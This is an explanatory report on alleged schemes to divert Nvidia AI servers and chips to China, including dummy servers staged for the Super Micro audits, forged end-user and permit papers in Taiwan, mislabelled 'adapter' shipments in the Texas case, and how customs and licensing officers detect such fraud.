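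Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* points out that some of these servers might qualify for a licence today. But the more lenient policy for H200-class chips would not have legalised this scheme, because it does not cover the B200 or re-exports from third countries, and all of these servers were allegedly re-exported from third countries.

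### The audit of August 2025

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on its shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Steven Chang tried to get the holds lifted and to weaken the review. They say Steven Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could access, and arranged for an auditor whom the indictment describes as "friendly". He also allegedly helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Flying Tiger had allegedly used a price quotation instead of a lease.

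In Fortune (2026), an outside commentator named Rybicki described a "Potemkin warehouse", a sham put up for visitors, that the compliance function had apparently not detected. The auditors did miss the dummies, but the remark is a little unfair to the compliance staff, who were evidently worried about this customer and had sensibly stopped shipments and asked to see the goods. According to prosecutors, the audit failed because one of the managers who helped to arrange it was in on the scheme.

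When the auditors came in August 2025, prosecutors say, the defendants had set up thousands of dummy servers at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. The servers from the spring had by then been gone for about three months. Prosecutors have published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, but they don't say who took the pictures or whether Super Micro used them in the audit.

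EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. The article's summary mentions "an inspection involving 2,107 servers", which is easy to mistake for the Commerce Department's visit, but the body attributes the count to the manufacturer's audit. Prosecutors give no exact number in either of their announcements, only "thousands". The figure of 2,107 is plausible, but it comes from press reporting.

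If it is right, the auditors counted only part of what Company-1 had bought. At $282,000 to $500,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 9,000 machines, so 2,107 would be about a quarter to two fifths of the total. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since Company-1 could have declared several sites or bought some of the servers after the audit. But nobody has said publicly how many servers the auditors expected to find, and the count means little without that number.

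It is also unclear who counted the servers. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. It doesn't say whether that buyer was Company-1 or how long the auditor was gone. He may be the "friendly" auditor whom Steven Chang allegedly arranged, though nobody has said so publicly. If he was supposed to be at the warehouse, part of the audit record describes things he did not see, and someone else must have supplied the information. That would be a worse failure than missing a good replica, because an absent auditor could be deceived without one.

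An auditor in the room could see the right number of machines, of the right shape, with Super Micro's labels on them. The auditors seem to have concluded from this that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone switched one on, which would have immediately exposed a machine that did not work.

The auditors could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. Companies buy AI servers to run them, and the machines lose value quickly as better chips appear. If servers are useful for five years, $510 million worth of them loses about $8.5 million in value each month they sit idle. An honest buyer may store servers for a few months while a data centre's electrical work is finished, and Company-1 may have told the auditors something like this. But the alleged leases showed that it already had enough data centre space, so it had little reason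 to leave the servers in a warehouse.

### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in a post-shipment verification, an end-use check made after delivery. The defendants knew about the visit in advance and, according to prosecutors, reused some of the same dummy servers.

Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed Sun and another broker, whom prosecutors call Broker-1, preparing the dummies. They took the dummies out of their boxes and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies. Then they packed the dummies back into Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection.

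Press accounts of this scene vary. Fortune (2026) describes it before turning to the Commerce Department's inspection, as if the men had been preparing for Super Micro's auditors, and The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* says the relabelled dummy was waiting for "the auditors". Prosecutors place the footage before the Commerce Department's visit, and the August audit left only the photographs. Tom's Hardware says the men moved stickers from real servers to dummies. That can't be quite right for the spring servers, which had left about seven months earlier. If the stickers were originals, somebody must have kept them when the logistics firm repackaged the machines. Prosecutors haven't said in their announcements where the stickers came from.

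They also haven't explained why the dummies needed new labels when some of them had already passed for real servers in August. The most likely reason is that the Commerce Department was interested in particular servers, whose serial numbers were not the ones on the dummies. A serial number lets an inspector match a machine to a sales record, but on these machines it was on a sticker that could be moved to another machine.

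Unless the men had several days or a lot of help, they must have expected the officer to look at only some of the machines. If two people each took five minutes to relabel a server and its box, they would finish 240 in a ten-hour day, far short of 2,107. The men may even have known which machines the officer would check. With a list of serial numbers sent ahead, they would have known exactly which stickers to prepare, but this remains a guess because prosecutors have not published the notice that Company-1 received before the visit.

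Sun, who had allegedly helped build the display, stayed for the inspection. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that he answered questions while posing as an assistant at the law firm representing the buyer. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, adds that he made false statements to the officer about servers that had already gone to China. If he did pose as an assistant, a quick call to the firm to check whether he worked there would have raised serious doubt about the whole visit without anyone opening a box.

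The officer could see Super Micro's boxes, labels with serial numbers on the boxes and the machines, and a man who spoke for the customer's lawyers. If he compared the numbers with a list, they presumably matched. The people under inspection supplied both the labels and Sun's answers, which were the evidence the display was designed to provide. As with the August audit, there is no public sign that the officer ran any of the machines.

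It is unclear whether the officer believed what he saw. Fortune writes that the men used the dummies to "fool" the Commerce Department, but prosecutors say only that the defendants staged them "in an attempt to pass an inspection", and they haven't published the officer's findings. The court received the indictment three months after the visit, which is quick for a case built on encrypted messages and two years of sales, so investigators were probably already looking at Company-1 when the officer arrived. He may have gone there with doubts, in which case the false answers gave prosecutors further evidence of concealment.

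The video is also the best evidence in the case that outsiders can judge for themselves. Messages need interpretation, and a lawyer can argue that someone else produced a false lease. It is much harder to give an innocent reason for using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas just before a government inspection. The footage shows Sun and Broker-1 but not Liaw or Steven Chang, so prosecutors will need other evidence to connect those two to the warehouse.

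### The pleas and the company's answer

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty at first, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, a Russian report relaying Bloomberg. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, while Sun remained in custody as his lawyer negotiated bail.

Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported from a court filing that he admitted four counts. Three are the conspiracies charged in the March indictment, to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth is new and concerns obstruction of justice. The reports don't say what he did to obstruct it. The count may well relate to the December inspection, but it could also relate to something he did later, after he knew of the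 investigation.

His agreement with prosecutors requires him to give information and to testify if they ask, according to EconoTimes. It dates the agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea, though that may be the day the document became public. He is under home detention in New York, two of his bank accounts in Taiwan are frozen, and the court is to sentence him on 8 September 2027. He has a strong reason to cooperate, because a judge who sentences him after a trial can take his testimony into account. Liaw's lawyers can easily use that incentive to attack his testimony.

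Liaw has not publicly set out his defence in detail. Sun's admission that a conspiracy existed doesn't prove that Liaw belonged to it, and prosecutors will have to show that he knew the servers were going to China. He had a possible motive, because a head of business development wants large orders and Company-1 placed some very large ones. But he also had a great deal to lose if anyone discovered the scheme. Tom's Hardware put his own shares in Super Micro at nearly half a billion dollars, and the company's shares fell by more than a quarter after the charges became public.

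Liaw's trial was originally set for 2 November 2026, a date that still appears in some reports of Sun's plea. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that the trial had moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Such a subpoena orders the recipient to hand over documents or give testimony, and receiving one does not make a company a suspect. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes gave 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date but didn't say whether the trial would begin then. That report is more recent, so the March date has probably been dropped too. Steven Chang is still at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Reuters could not reach his lawyer.

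Since the charges became public, Super Micro has stressed that prosecutors have not charged the company and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reported that the company immediately put Liaw and Steven Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. A week later, after Liaw had resigned from the board, chief executive Charles Liang wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the men had deceived the company too. In August, Super Micro said an independent investigation had found that its current senior managers had not known of the scheme, according to *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* from 聯合新聞網 (UDN).

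The alleged dummies partly support the company's claim. There would be little reason to build thousands of replicas to deceive a compliance team that already knew the truth, so if the allegation is right, at least the auditors and the people they reported to were being misled. The allegation is weaker evidence that others at the company were misled. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development, and according to prosecutors, two of the company's best-informed people were helping the customer. Shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of hiding how far it depended on illegal sales to China. Their case concerns what the company told investors, so they could win even if every auditor acted in good faith.

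## How are export permits and customs papers falsified?

The false papers in the Taiwanese case were at first meant for Super Micro and Nvidia. But the servers also had to pass Taiwanese customs, and in spring 2026 customs officers asked Flying Tiger's exporter for a strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) permit, which he did not have. Prosecutors say he tried to get one with invented evidence.

### How Taiwan's permit works

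Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act forbids exporting SHTC without permission from the International Trade Administration, an agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The exporter must truthfully state the goods' intended use and final user, and may not change either without permission. The ministry stressed in February 2026 that the permit rule is not a ban, according to UDN's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*. The agency issues the permit unless it finds a risk that the goods will help somebody build weapons.

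Goods need a permit if they are on one of the ministry's control lists, which cover military goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and goods that are sensitive for particular countries such as Iran. Unlisted goods also need one if they might be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The ministry's notice *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022) lists warning signs of such a deal. For example, the buyer refuses to name the end user or has almost no business history, the product does not suit the buyer's business, the final recipient is a freight company, or the route or labelling is odd for no good reason. Nearly the same list could help investigators find diverted AI servers.

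Taiwan's trade agency, 貿易署, decides ordinary export permit applications within three working days, according to its flow chart of the review, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024). It consults others if the goods are on the lists for Iran or North Korea, or if it has doubts about the foreign buyer. The authority responsible for that type of product then has ten working days to judge whether the declared use fits the product. Taiwan's missions abroad or other agencies have fifteen to check on the buyer, and the trade agency also collects the views of American officials who help with the checks. So if an exporter applies to send a computer to a Japanese company that is on no list, the reviewer may have only three working days to decide and only the applicant's own file to rely on.

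The permit matters only if customs officers ask for it. The Taiwan High Court described how they do this in its January 2025 judgment against GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese computer maker Gigabyte. In December 2018 GIGAIPC tried to send a customer in Isfahan, Iran, a shipment that included panel computers, which are industrial screens with built-in computers. It signed a declaration that the goods were not strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), and declared the computers under the tariff code for indicator panels.

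Every export declaration includes such a code, and some codes indicate that the goods need a permit. A Taipei customs officer named Yang read the catalogue and manuals that came with the shipment, saw that the panels contained computers, and changed the code to the correct one, which was on the Iran list. Yang sent the freight company an electronic request for the missing permit, and GIGAIPC had to withdraw the shipment. Yang later testified that he usually starts from the declared name of the goods and looks up the code used for earlier shipments of the same product. Customs makes the first judgment, and the trade agency makes the final decision.

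The exporter supplies the name, the code and the signed declaration, so an officer needs some reason to look further. Yang had a reason because exporters must attach catalogues for everything they send to Iran. A shipment to Japan presumably attracts less attention.

### The 56 servers declared for Japan

Yu, the trader accused of exporting the servers, had allegedly sent 74 of Flying Tiger's 130 servers abroad when he declared the last 56. He declared them for export to the Japanese company that prosecutors say the group controlled, to which he had already sent eight. According to UDN's fullest account of the indictment, officers noticed something wrong this time and told him to get an SHTC permit before exporting them.

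UDN doesn't report what the officers noticed or which rule they applied. The rule isn't obvious because Taiwan's control list lacks 3A090, the number under which the United States controls advanced chips. According to UDN, Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, pointed out this gap at a parliamentary hearing in late 2026. The officers may have used the rule for unlisted goods or another entry on the list. In the Texas case, American officials classified some of Super Micro's GPU servers under 5A002, a category for products with encryption. *戰略性高科技貨品(Strategic High-Tech Commodities, SHTC)輸出入規定暨實務* (2018), a presentation by 經濟部國際貿易局, the trade agency's predecessor, indicates that Taiwan's list of goods with civilian and military uses follows the same numbering system.

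If a B300 server needed a permit for Japan, it presumably needed one for Indonesia and China as well. But the published accounts don't mention a permit for the 74 servers that left or explain how Yu described them to customs. When prosecutors detained him in May, they said only that the group had planned to swap and relabel goods and declare them with false documents (林, 2026, *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見*).

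Yu applied to the trade agency for the permit. Prosecutors say he spliced together pages from Super Micro's website and attached the result as supporting material. They haven't said publicly what the altered pages showed. Since reviewers compare the product with its declared use, he may have wanted the servers to look like a less powerful model. The forgery was easy to expose, because a reviewer could have compared it with Super Micro's site in a few minutes or asked the company what it had sold under those serial numbers. A false letter from the Japanese company would have been harder to expose, since prosecutors say the group controlled the people who would have answered questions about it.

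The agency never issued the permit, but it is unclear whether a reviewer spotted the doctored pages. UDN reported in August that Yu's invented material had exposed the case, but it reported in another article that coast guard officers had come across his false export papers by chance while investigating drug smugglers. Both accounts could be true if the coast guard had the lead and the application supplied the proof. In UDN's fullest account, the case came to light while the application was still pending, so the agency may never have had to refuse it. Investigators searched 12 places on 20 May 2026, and the 56 servers stayed in Taiwan.

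Even a genuine permit would have given Yu only Taiwan's consent to export to Japan. He would still have needed a US licence to send the servers on to China. Taiwan's ministry regards American licences as mainly the responsibility of the American companies that order the goods. In November 2026 the ministry said that the American customer applies to BIS if Taiwanese manufacturers' exports fall under the new US rules, according to UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

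### Chips ordered in the name of a defence institute

Flying Tiger named itself as the end user and allegedly lied about its plans. In a case that New Taipei prosecutors announced in October 2026, the defendants allegedly used the name of the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST) instead, which develops weapons for Taiwan's armed forces. The chips were high-speed parts rather than AI processors. They came from the American companies Analog Devices and Texas Instruments and were for use in radar receivers, jammers and electronic reconnaissance.

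The lead defendant used to sell chips for a distributor, and so knew that both manufacturers had approved NCSIST as an end user. According to 曹 (2026), *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴*, from 2017 he and others falsely wrote the institute's name on purchase statements and stamped them with forged seals of its departments. The distributors accepted the papers, and the manufacturers delivered the chips. Prosecutors say the chips then went to Hong Kong, for Chinese research units building missiles and military radar.

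Some orders named the defendants' own companies or other Taiwanese firms as users, according to UDN's *冒中科院名義買ADI、德儀高速軍工晶片賣對岸 10業者起訴遭求重刑*. The buyers also made almost the same promises about sanctions and US export law that Flying Tiger's president signed for Super Micro.

A distributor could have exposed the use of NCSIST's name by asking the institute's purchasing office whether it had ordered the parts. The distributor would have had to look up the telephone number itself, because the forger could have put his own number on the order. NCSIST had no reason to confirm an order it had not placed. Super Micro faced a much harder test, because Flying Tiger had placed its own order and would have confirmed it.

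To export the chips from Taiwan, the defendants allegedly changed the outer packaging and marked the export declarations "Made in Taiwan". The chips came from the United States, Thailand, the Philippines and South Korea, and no processing in Taiwan had changed their origin. An officer might ask who had imported a foreign chip leaving Taiwan for Hong Kong, and on what terms, and the false origin avoided that question. The chips were on Taiwan's SHTC list, so they should have needed a permit, but neither account mentions an application.

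Prosecutors put the profit at more than NT$300 million (about $9.3 million). They charged ten people with fraud, forgery and money laundering, and are seeking ten years in prison for the lead defendant. The reports of the indictment don't include the defendants' responses, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* found no public comment from either manufacturer. By the prosecutors' dates, some defendants sold chips this way for about eight years. It's unclear why nobody at the distributors noticed that NCSIST hadn't placed the orders made in its name, since a real buyer would normally have called about deliveries or payment.

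### Nvidia boards shipped as "adapters"

In the Texas case, which US authorities call Operation Gatekeeper, the people who handled the goods allegedly lied about what the goods were. They sent Nvidia boards, each carrying several GPUs, to US warehouses, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with stickers reading "SANDKYAN". Investigators found no company or brand of that name.

On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent watched two of the workers in a New Jersey warehouse. They had brought sheets of printed labels with new barcodes, and one of them told the agent that the change was for "export purposes". When agents returned the next day, they found that someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New labels described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, and gave new product and serial numbers. Fox's sworn account counts the origin among the false details, but it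 may have been closer to the truth than the others, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips.

In customs filings from March 2025 onward, a New York shipping company declared "adapter" goods for export to an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. It marked them "no license required" and left blank the field for the export control classification number, the code that would have identified them as restricted. Nvidia boards needed no licence for Canada, so "no license required" might have been correct for the declared destination even if the filing had described the goods honestly. But a customs officer who saw tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs going to a freight depot would probably have asked who was buying them. For one shipment in March, the bill of lading listed three pallets of "adapter groups" for a logistics company in Hong Kong, a destination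 for which Nvidia's boards did need a licence. The shipper's instructions and the invoices described the contents as 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group".

The seller on one of those invoices was a company in Colorado. Agents visited its address and found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. They also found no valid bank account or business activity for it. An invoice in the New Jersey warehouse listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 GPUs and Australia as the destination. The papers for the goods were therefore inconsistent.

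The best evidence that the false description was deliberate is the accurate list the owners kept for themselves. When the agents took the goods away, the owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them. They offered him $1 million for their return but insisted on an inspection first. The six people they sent carried a list of 91 H200 boards and 43 A100 modules, among other things, with photographs of Nvidia boards under SANDKYAN labels. BIS detained goods worth about $30.3 million.

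Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, recruited the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. When an associate asked for false labels on another batch of GPUs, Yuan allegedly told an employee not to put them on because they would look suspicious. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and left the boards unlabelled. An invented brand is a weak disguise, since an officer who looks it up will find nothing.

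Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in the case in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs, using falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and their recipients. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. When the department announced the case in December 2025, Yuan and another man, Fanyue Gong, were in custody on conspiracy charges that prosecutors still had to prove.

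### Has anyone forged an export licence?

None of these prosecutions has proved that anyone counterfeited a licence for advanced chips. In the New York and Los Angeles cases, prosecutors describe false end-user papers. In the Texas case, Fox found neither a valid licence nor a licence application for the goods that BIS detained. The forged seals in the New Taipei case were those of a supposed buyer.

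The early stage of the Keelung case comes closest to an exception. When prosecutors asked a court to detain Yu and two others in May 2026, they suspected the men of offences that included using a forged official document, 林 reported. In Taiwanese law, that means a document in the name of a public authority, which could include a permit. But reports of the August indictment mention forgery only in general terms, and the only permit they describe is one that Yu applied for and never got. Prosecutors may have dropped the earlier suspicion, or the reports may have left out a detail.

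Smugglers have had little reason to forge an export licence, because one enquiry to BIS would expose the forgery. Until November 2026 they could avoid needing a licence by declaring a destination such as Malaysia or Thailand. Sales to such destinations now need one, so smugglers have to obtain a genuine licence by deception, forge one, or declare a different country. Forgeries may therefore become more common, especially to deceive private sellers and freight companies, which presumably can't search BIS's files.

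### Why Taiwan charges forgery and breach of trust

Taiwanese courts do not enforce American export rules, so the Keelung prosecutors needed an offence under Taiwanese law. The obvious candidate was Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, which punishes sending SHTC to a controlled area without permission with up to five years in prison. But the law lets the ministry decide which areas are controlled, and for which goods. The ministry told the High Court in the GIGAIPC case that the areas are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and, for some goods only, mainland China.

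For China, those goods are 12 kinds of item, including machines for polishing wafers and stripping photoresist in chip factories, but not AI servers. Liu Wei-lien, the head of the trade agency, told legislators in June 2026 that the restriction was meant to protect the competitive advantage of Taiwan's industry, according to UDN. This explains why the list covers chipmaking machines but not the finished chips that the US government worries about.

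Article 27-2 sets a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million for sending SHTC anywhere else without a permit. The maximum is about $93,000, a third of what Lui paid for one H100 server. For a group that allegedly made $21 million from 74 servers, such a fine would have been a minor expense, at least if the agency treated the shipments as one violation.

The GIGAIPC case shows that the law is much stricter when the destination is a controlled area. After Yang asked for the permit, Liu, the sales manager responsible for the order, arranged with the Iranian customer to send the same computers to a logistics company in Hong Kong. She explained in a group chat that the goods had to return to GIGAIPC first because, if they went straight from customs to Hong Kong and then to Iran, "it will have record in custom". The shipment left for Hong Kong without difficulty on 24 December 2018, a week after the second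 declaration, because Hong Kong was not a controlled area.

GIGAIPC's lawyers argued that the law required the computers to have reached Iran, and that nobody had proved they did. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the statute's word for "send to" expresses a direction, and that Taiwan's last chance to stop goods is at its own border, before they arrive anywhere. It was enough that Liu sent the computers with Iran as the real destination. The lawyers also submitted an expert assessment that a product of the same specification was not SHTC, but the judges found that the assessors had checked only the list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and not the Iran list.

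The court also held the company responsible because it had no effective training or internal checks that might have stopped Liu. It rejected both GIGAIPC's appeal and the prosecutors', leaving the company's conviction in place. Liu had admitted the offence, and the court had already dealt with her separately. The trade bureau had earlier declined to punish GIGAIPC for the false declaration of 17 December because it was a first and minor violation. The company's criminal liability came from the shipment a week later.

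A detour through Hong Kong did not protect a company that sent industrial computers to Iran. By the same reasoning, Flying Tiger's detours through Indonesia and Japan would not have protected it if AI servers had been on the list for China. Because they weren't, the Keelung prosecutors turned to the criminal code. A false end-user statement and false permit evidence can support a forgery charge. Under Taiwanese law, forgery can also cover false entries that people make in their own business records. Breach of trust applies to someone who manages another's affairs and harms them by violating that duty, so it fits employees who allegedly misled Nvidia and Super Micro.

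The longest sentence prosecutors have requested, five years, is also the maximum under Article 27, but the two charges require them to prove different things. In the GIGAIPC case, the court asked what the goods were, where they were going and whether Liu knew. In Keelung, the judges must decide what Chang and the others owed their employers and whether they harmed those employers. Nvidia's support for Chang therefore matters more than in an ordinary smuggling trial, because the company is the alleged victim of his breach of trust. The charge also ties the case to the manufacturers' private rules. Someone who obtained B300 servers without making any promises and shipped them to China under truthful papers would probably have risked no more than the fine.

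The New Taipei prosecutors charged the defendants with fraud rather than breach of trust, probably because most of them were outsiders who tricked the distributors into selling. The chips in that case had obvious military uses and were on Taiwan's control list, but they went to Hong Kong, so the prison terms in Article 27 apparently could not be applied there either.

In October 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export controls, so that anyone who sent them to China without permission would face criminal charges under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no date, according to UDN's sister paper World Journal. UDN reported that legislators from the governing party have proposed going further, with up to ten years in prison and fines of up to NT$10 million. Those penalties would also apply to people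 who route the goods through a third country.

Lin, the law professor, thinks the ministry could close the gap without adding an article to the law, which already allows it to extend the list for China by public notice. He is probably right that it has this power, because the High Court upheld the ministry's Iran list in the GIGAIPC case. A notice would be quicker than a statute, but it would not change the fines or prison terms, and Lin wants fines that rise with the value of the goods. Neither a notice nor a statute would affect the Keelung defendants, because Taiwan does not punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

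## How do customs and licensing officers find false papers?

Taiwanese customs officers let 74 of Flying Tiger's servers leave before they questioned the last 56. False papers are hard to spot because the exporter writes nearly everything an officer reads about a shipment, and most shipments are legitimate. To find a false paper, the officer needs to check it against something the exporter did not write, such as the licensing agency's file, the manufacturer's sales ledger or the contents of the crate.

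### Matching a declaration with a permit

The simplest check is against the licensing agency's records. An American exporter who has a licence enters its number in the electronic customs declaration, and officials can look up whether BIS issued that licence and to whom. This should expose a counterfeit, as well as a genuine licence used for a different buyer.

Checking licence numbers doesn't help when a declaration mentions no licence. The shippers in the Texas case allegedly wrote "no license required" and left the classification code blank, so officials had no number to look up. In such cases, someone first has to doubt the description of the goods.

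On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport inspected a shipment said to contain electric components and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. The servers had come from one Asian country and were about to be sent to another without the permit Malaysia requires. The airport's customs director would not say where the chips came from or where they were going. She believed the syndicate behind the shipment had made five such attempts, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers at the airport. Investigators have called in a Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment, but the report mentions no charges.

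Malaysia introduced the permit in July 2025, under American pressure. It covers high-performance American AI chips, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. The rule applies to transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports, so it covered the servers in this case. Officers found them in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can wait for an onward flight without formally entering the country. Customs officials said the syndicate had chosen Malaysia so that no restrictions would apply on the next leg. Before July 2025 that plan might have worked, and an officer who opened the crates would have had little to object to except the description of the goods.

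The servers were worth about $407,000 each. Officials haven't said what value the papers listed or why they picked this shipment. The true value would have looked absurdly high for "electric components", and a low one would have looked odd given the cost of flying a few tonnes of them across Asia.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could help officers detect diverted servers, because a company that imports 130 servers and secretly sends them abroad will use almost no electricity. The power company also has its own record of how much electricity the importer uses.

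### Choosing which shipments to question

Customs officers can open only a small share of crates, so they rank shipments by risk. US Customs and Border Protection does this with software, the Automated Targeting System, which compares declarations with earlier trade, lists of suspects and rules that analysts write. The agency doesn't publish the rules because smugglers could use them to avoid inspection.

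The red flags, or warning signs, that BIS publishes for exporters give a fair idea of what officials look for. The list in its regulations closely resembles the Taiwanese ministry's and includes a buyer who declines installation and maintenance that a normal customer would want.

In May 2025 BIS added warning signs specific to AI chips. One is a customer that bought no such chips before the October 2022 controls. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run what it is ordering. The warning that fitted Flying Tiger was public about four months before the visit to Chief Telecom.

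An exporter can still make a sale that raises a red flag, but has to resolve the flag before shipping. If he ignores it, the law may treat him as having known the truth. The November 2026 rule makes this stricter for data centres. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not document its checks on its own customers, the exporter has a red flag to resolve, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

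Honest companies also show these warning signs. Most firms that rent out AI computing power are young, so they bought nothing before October 2022, and many buy through distributors. The signs therefore help officers decide whom to question but are poor grounds for refusal. The seller also sees most of them before any officer does, and if it doesn't report them, officials have to ask for its records.

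### From a records request to a criminal inquiry

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best public example of these tools being used one after another. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement on 16 November.

Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, which the department hasn't described. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department announced charges, and Megaspeed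 denies wrongdoing, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative American news site.

Asking for the supplier's records before the visit makes sense because an inspector who knows what the company bought can ask about anything missing. Without them, the inspector can count only what the customer chooses to show. A front company can prepare its own papers for a visit, but it doesn't control its supplier's records. These records should include indirect sales, since a buyer may never have dealt with Nvidia. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), by the law firm Diaz Trade Law, warns that investigators may go through a company's purchases in its supplier's files before contacting the company.

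Nvidia sells mainly to partners, so investigators tracing an indirect sale may need the server manufacturer's and the distributor's records as well as Nvidia's ledger to learn which machines went where. The two departments haven't said whether the agents in Singapore counted servers or, if they did, whether the number matched, so outsiders can't tell whether the check found anything.

Critics have since focused on Megaspeed's absence from the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send American technology without a licence. Commerce had still not added the company by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). RedState reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision was Commerce's. Senator Maria Cantwell, the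 senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of delay despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Nvidia's own list was a weaker substitute for the Entity List because it bound only Nvidia, whereas an Entity List entry would have applied to every seller. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. If Megaspeed did keep buying, the purchases may have gone through those subsidiaries or through other sellers.

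EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce suspended its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, which may explain the delay. Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back to avoid disturbing a criminal case. But the usual worry, that a listing would alert the suspect, can't have mattered much here, because agents had already interviewed the chief executive in her offices. Neither department has given its reasons.

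The departments don't normally comment on open investigations, they said, and they issued the statement only because the case had become a scandal. Other inquiries may have followed the same path without anyone outside hearing of it.

### Visits abroad and the people who make them

The Commerce Department's visit to Company-1 took place after delivery. BIS can also make a pre-licence check, in which an officer looks into the buyer before the agency decides on an application. Officers stationed at American embassies do much of this work, and agents travelling from the United States do some of it.

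An American officer needs the consent of the host government or the company to enter a warehouse in Singapore or Thailand. He usually needs an appointment too, so the people he is checking have time to prepare. Company-1 allegedly used that time to stick new serial numbers on dummy servers. Under an October 2022 policy, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin placing the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more cumbersome. After 60 more days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

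Cooperation can also fail on the American side. RedState reports that Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments. It cites two unnamed people familiar with the case who described limited cooperation from Washington. Singapore's police could question people and visit offices, but the sales records were in the United States, so each government needed evidence that the other could get.

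Few officers have ever done this work. BIS reported about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, covering all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found the same year that one officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Both figures predate the shipments in the New York and Taiwanese cases and may have changed.

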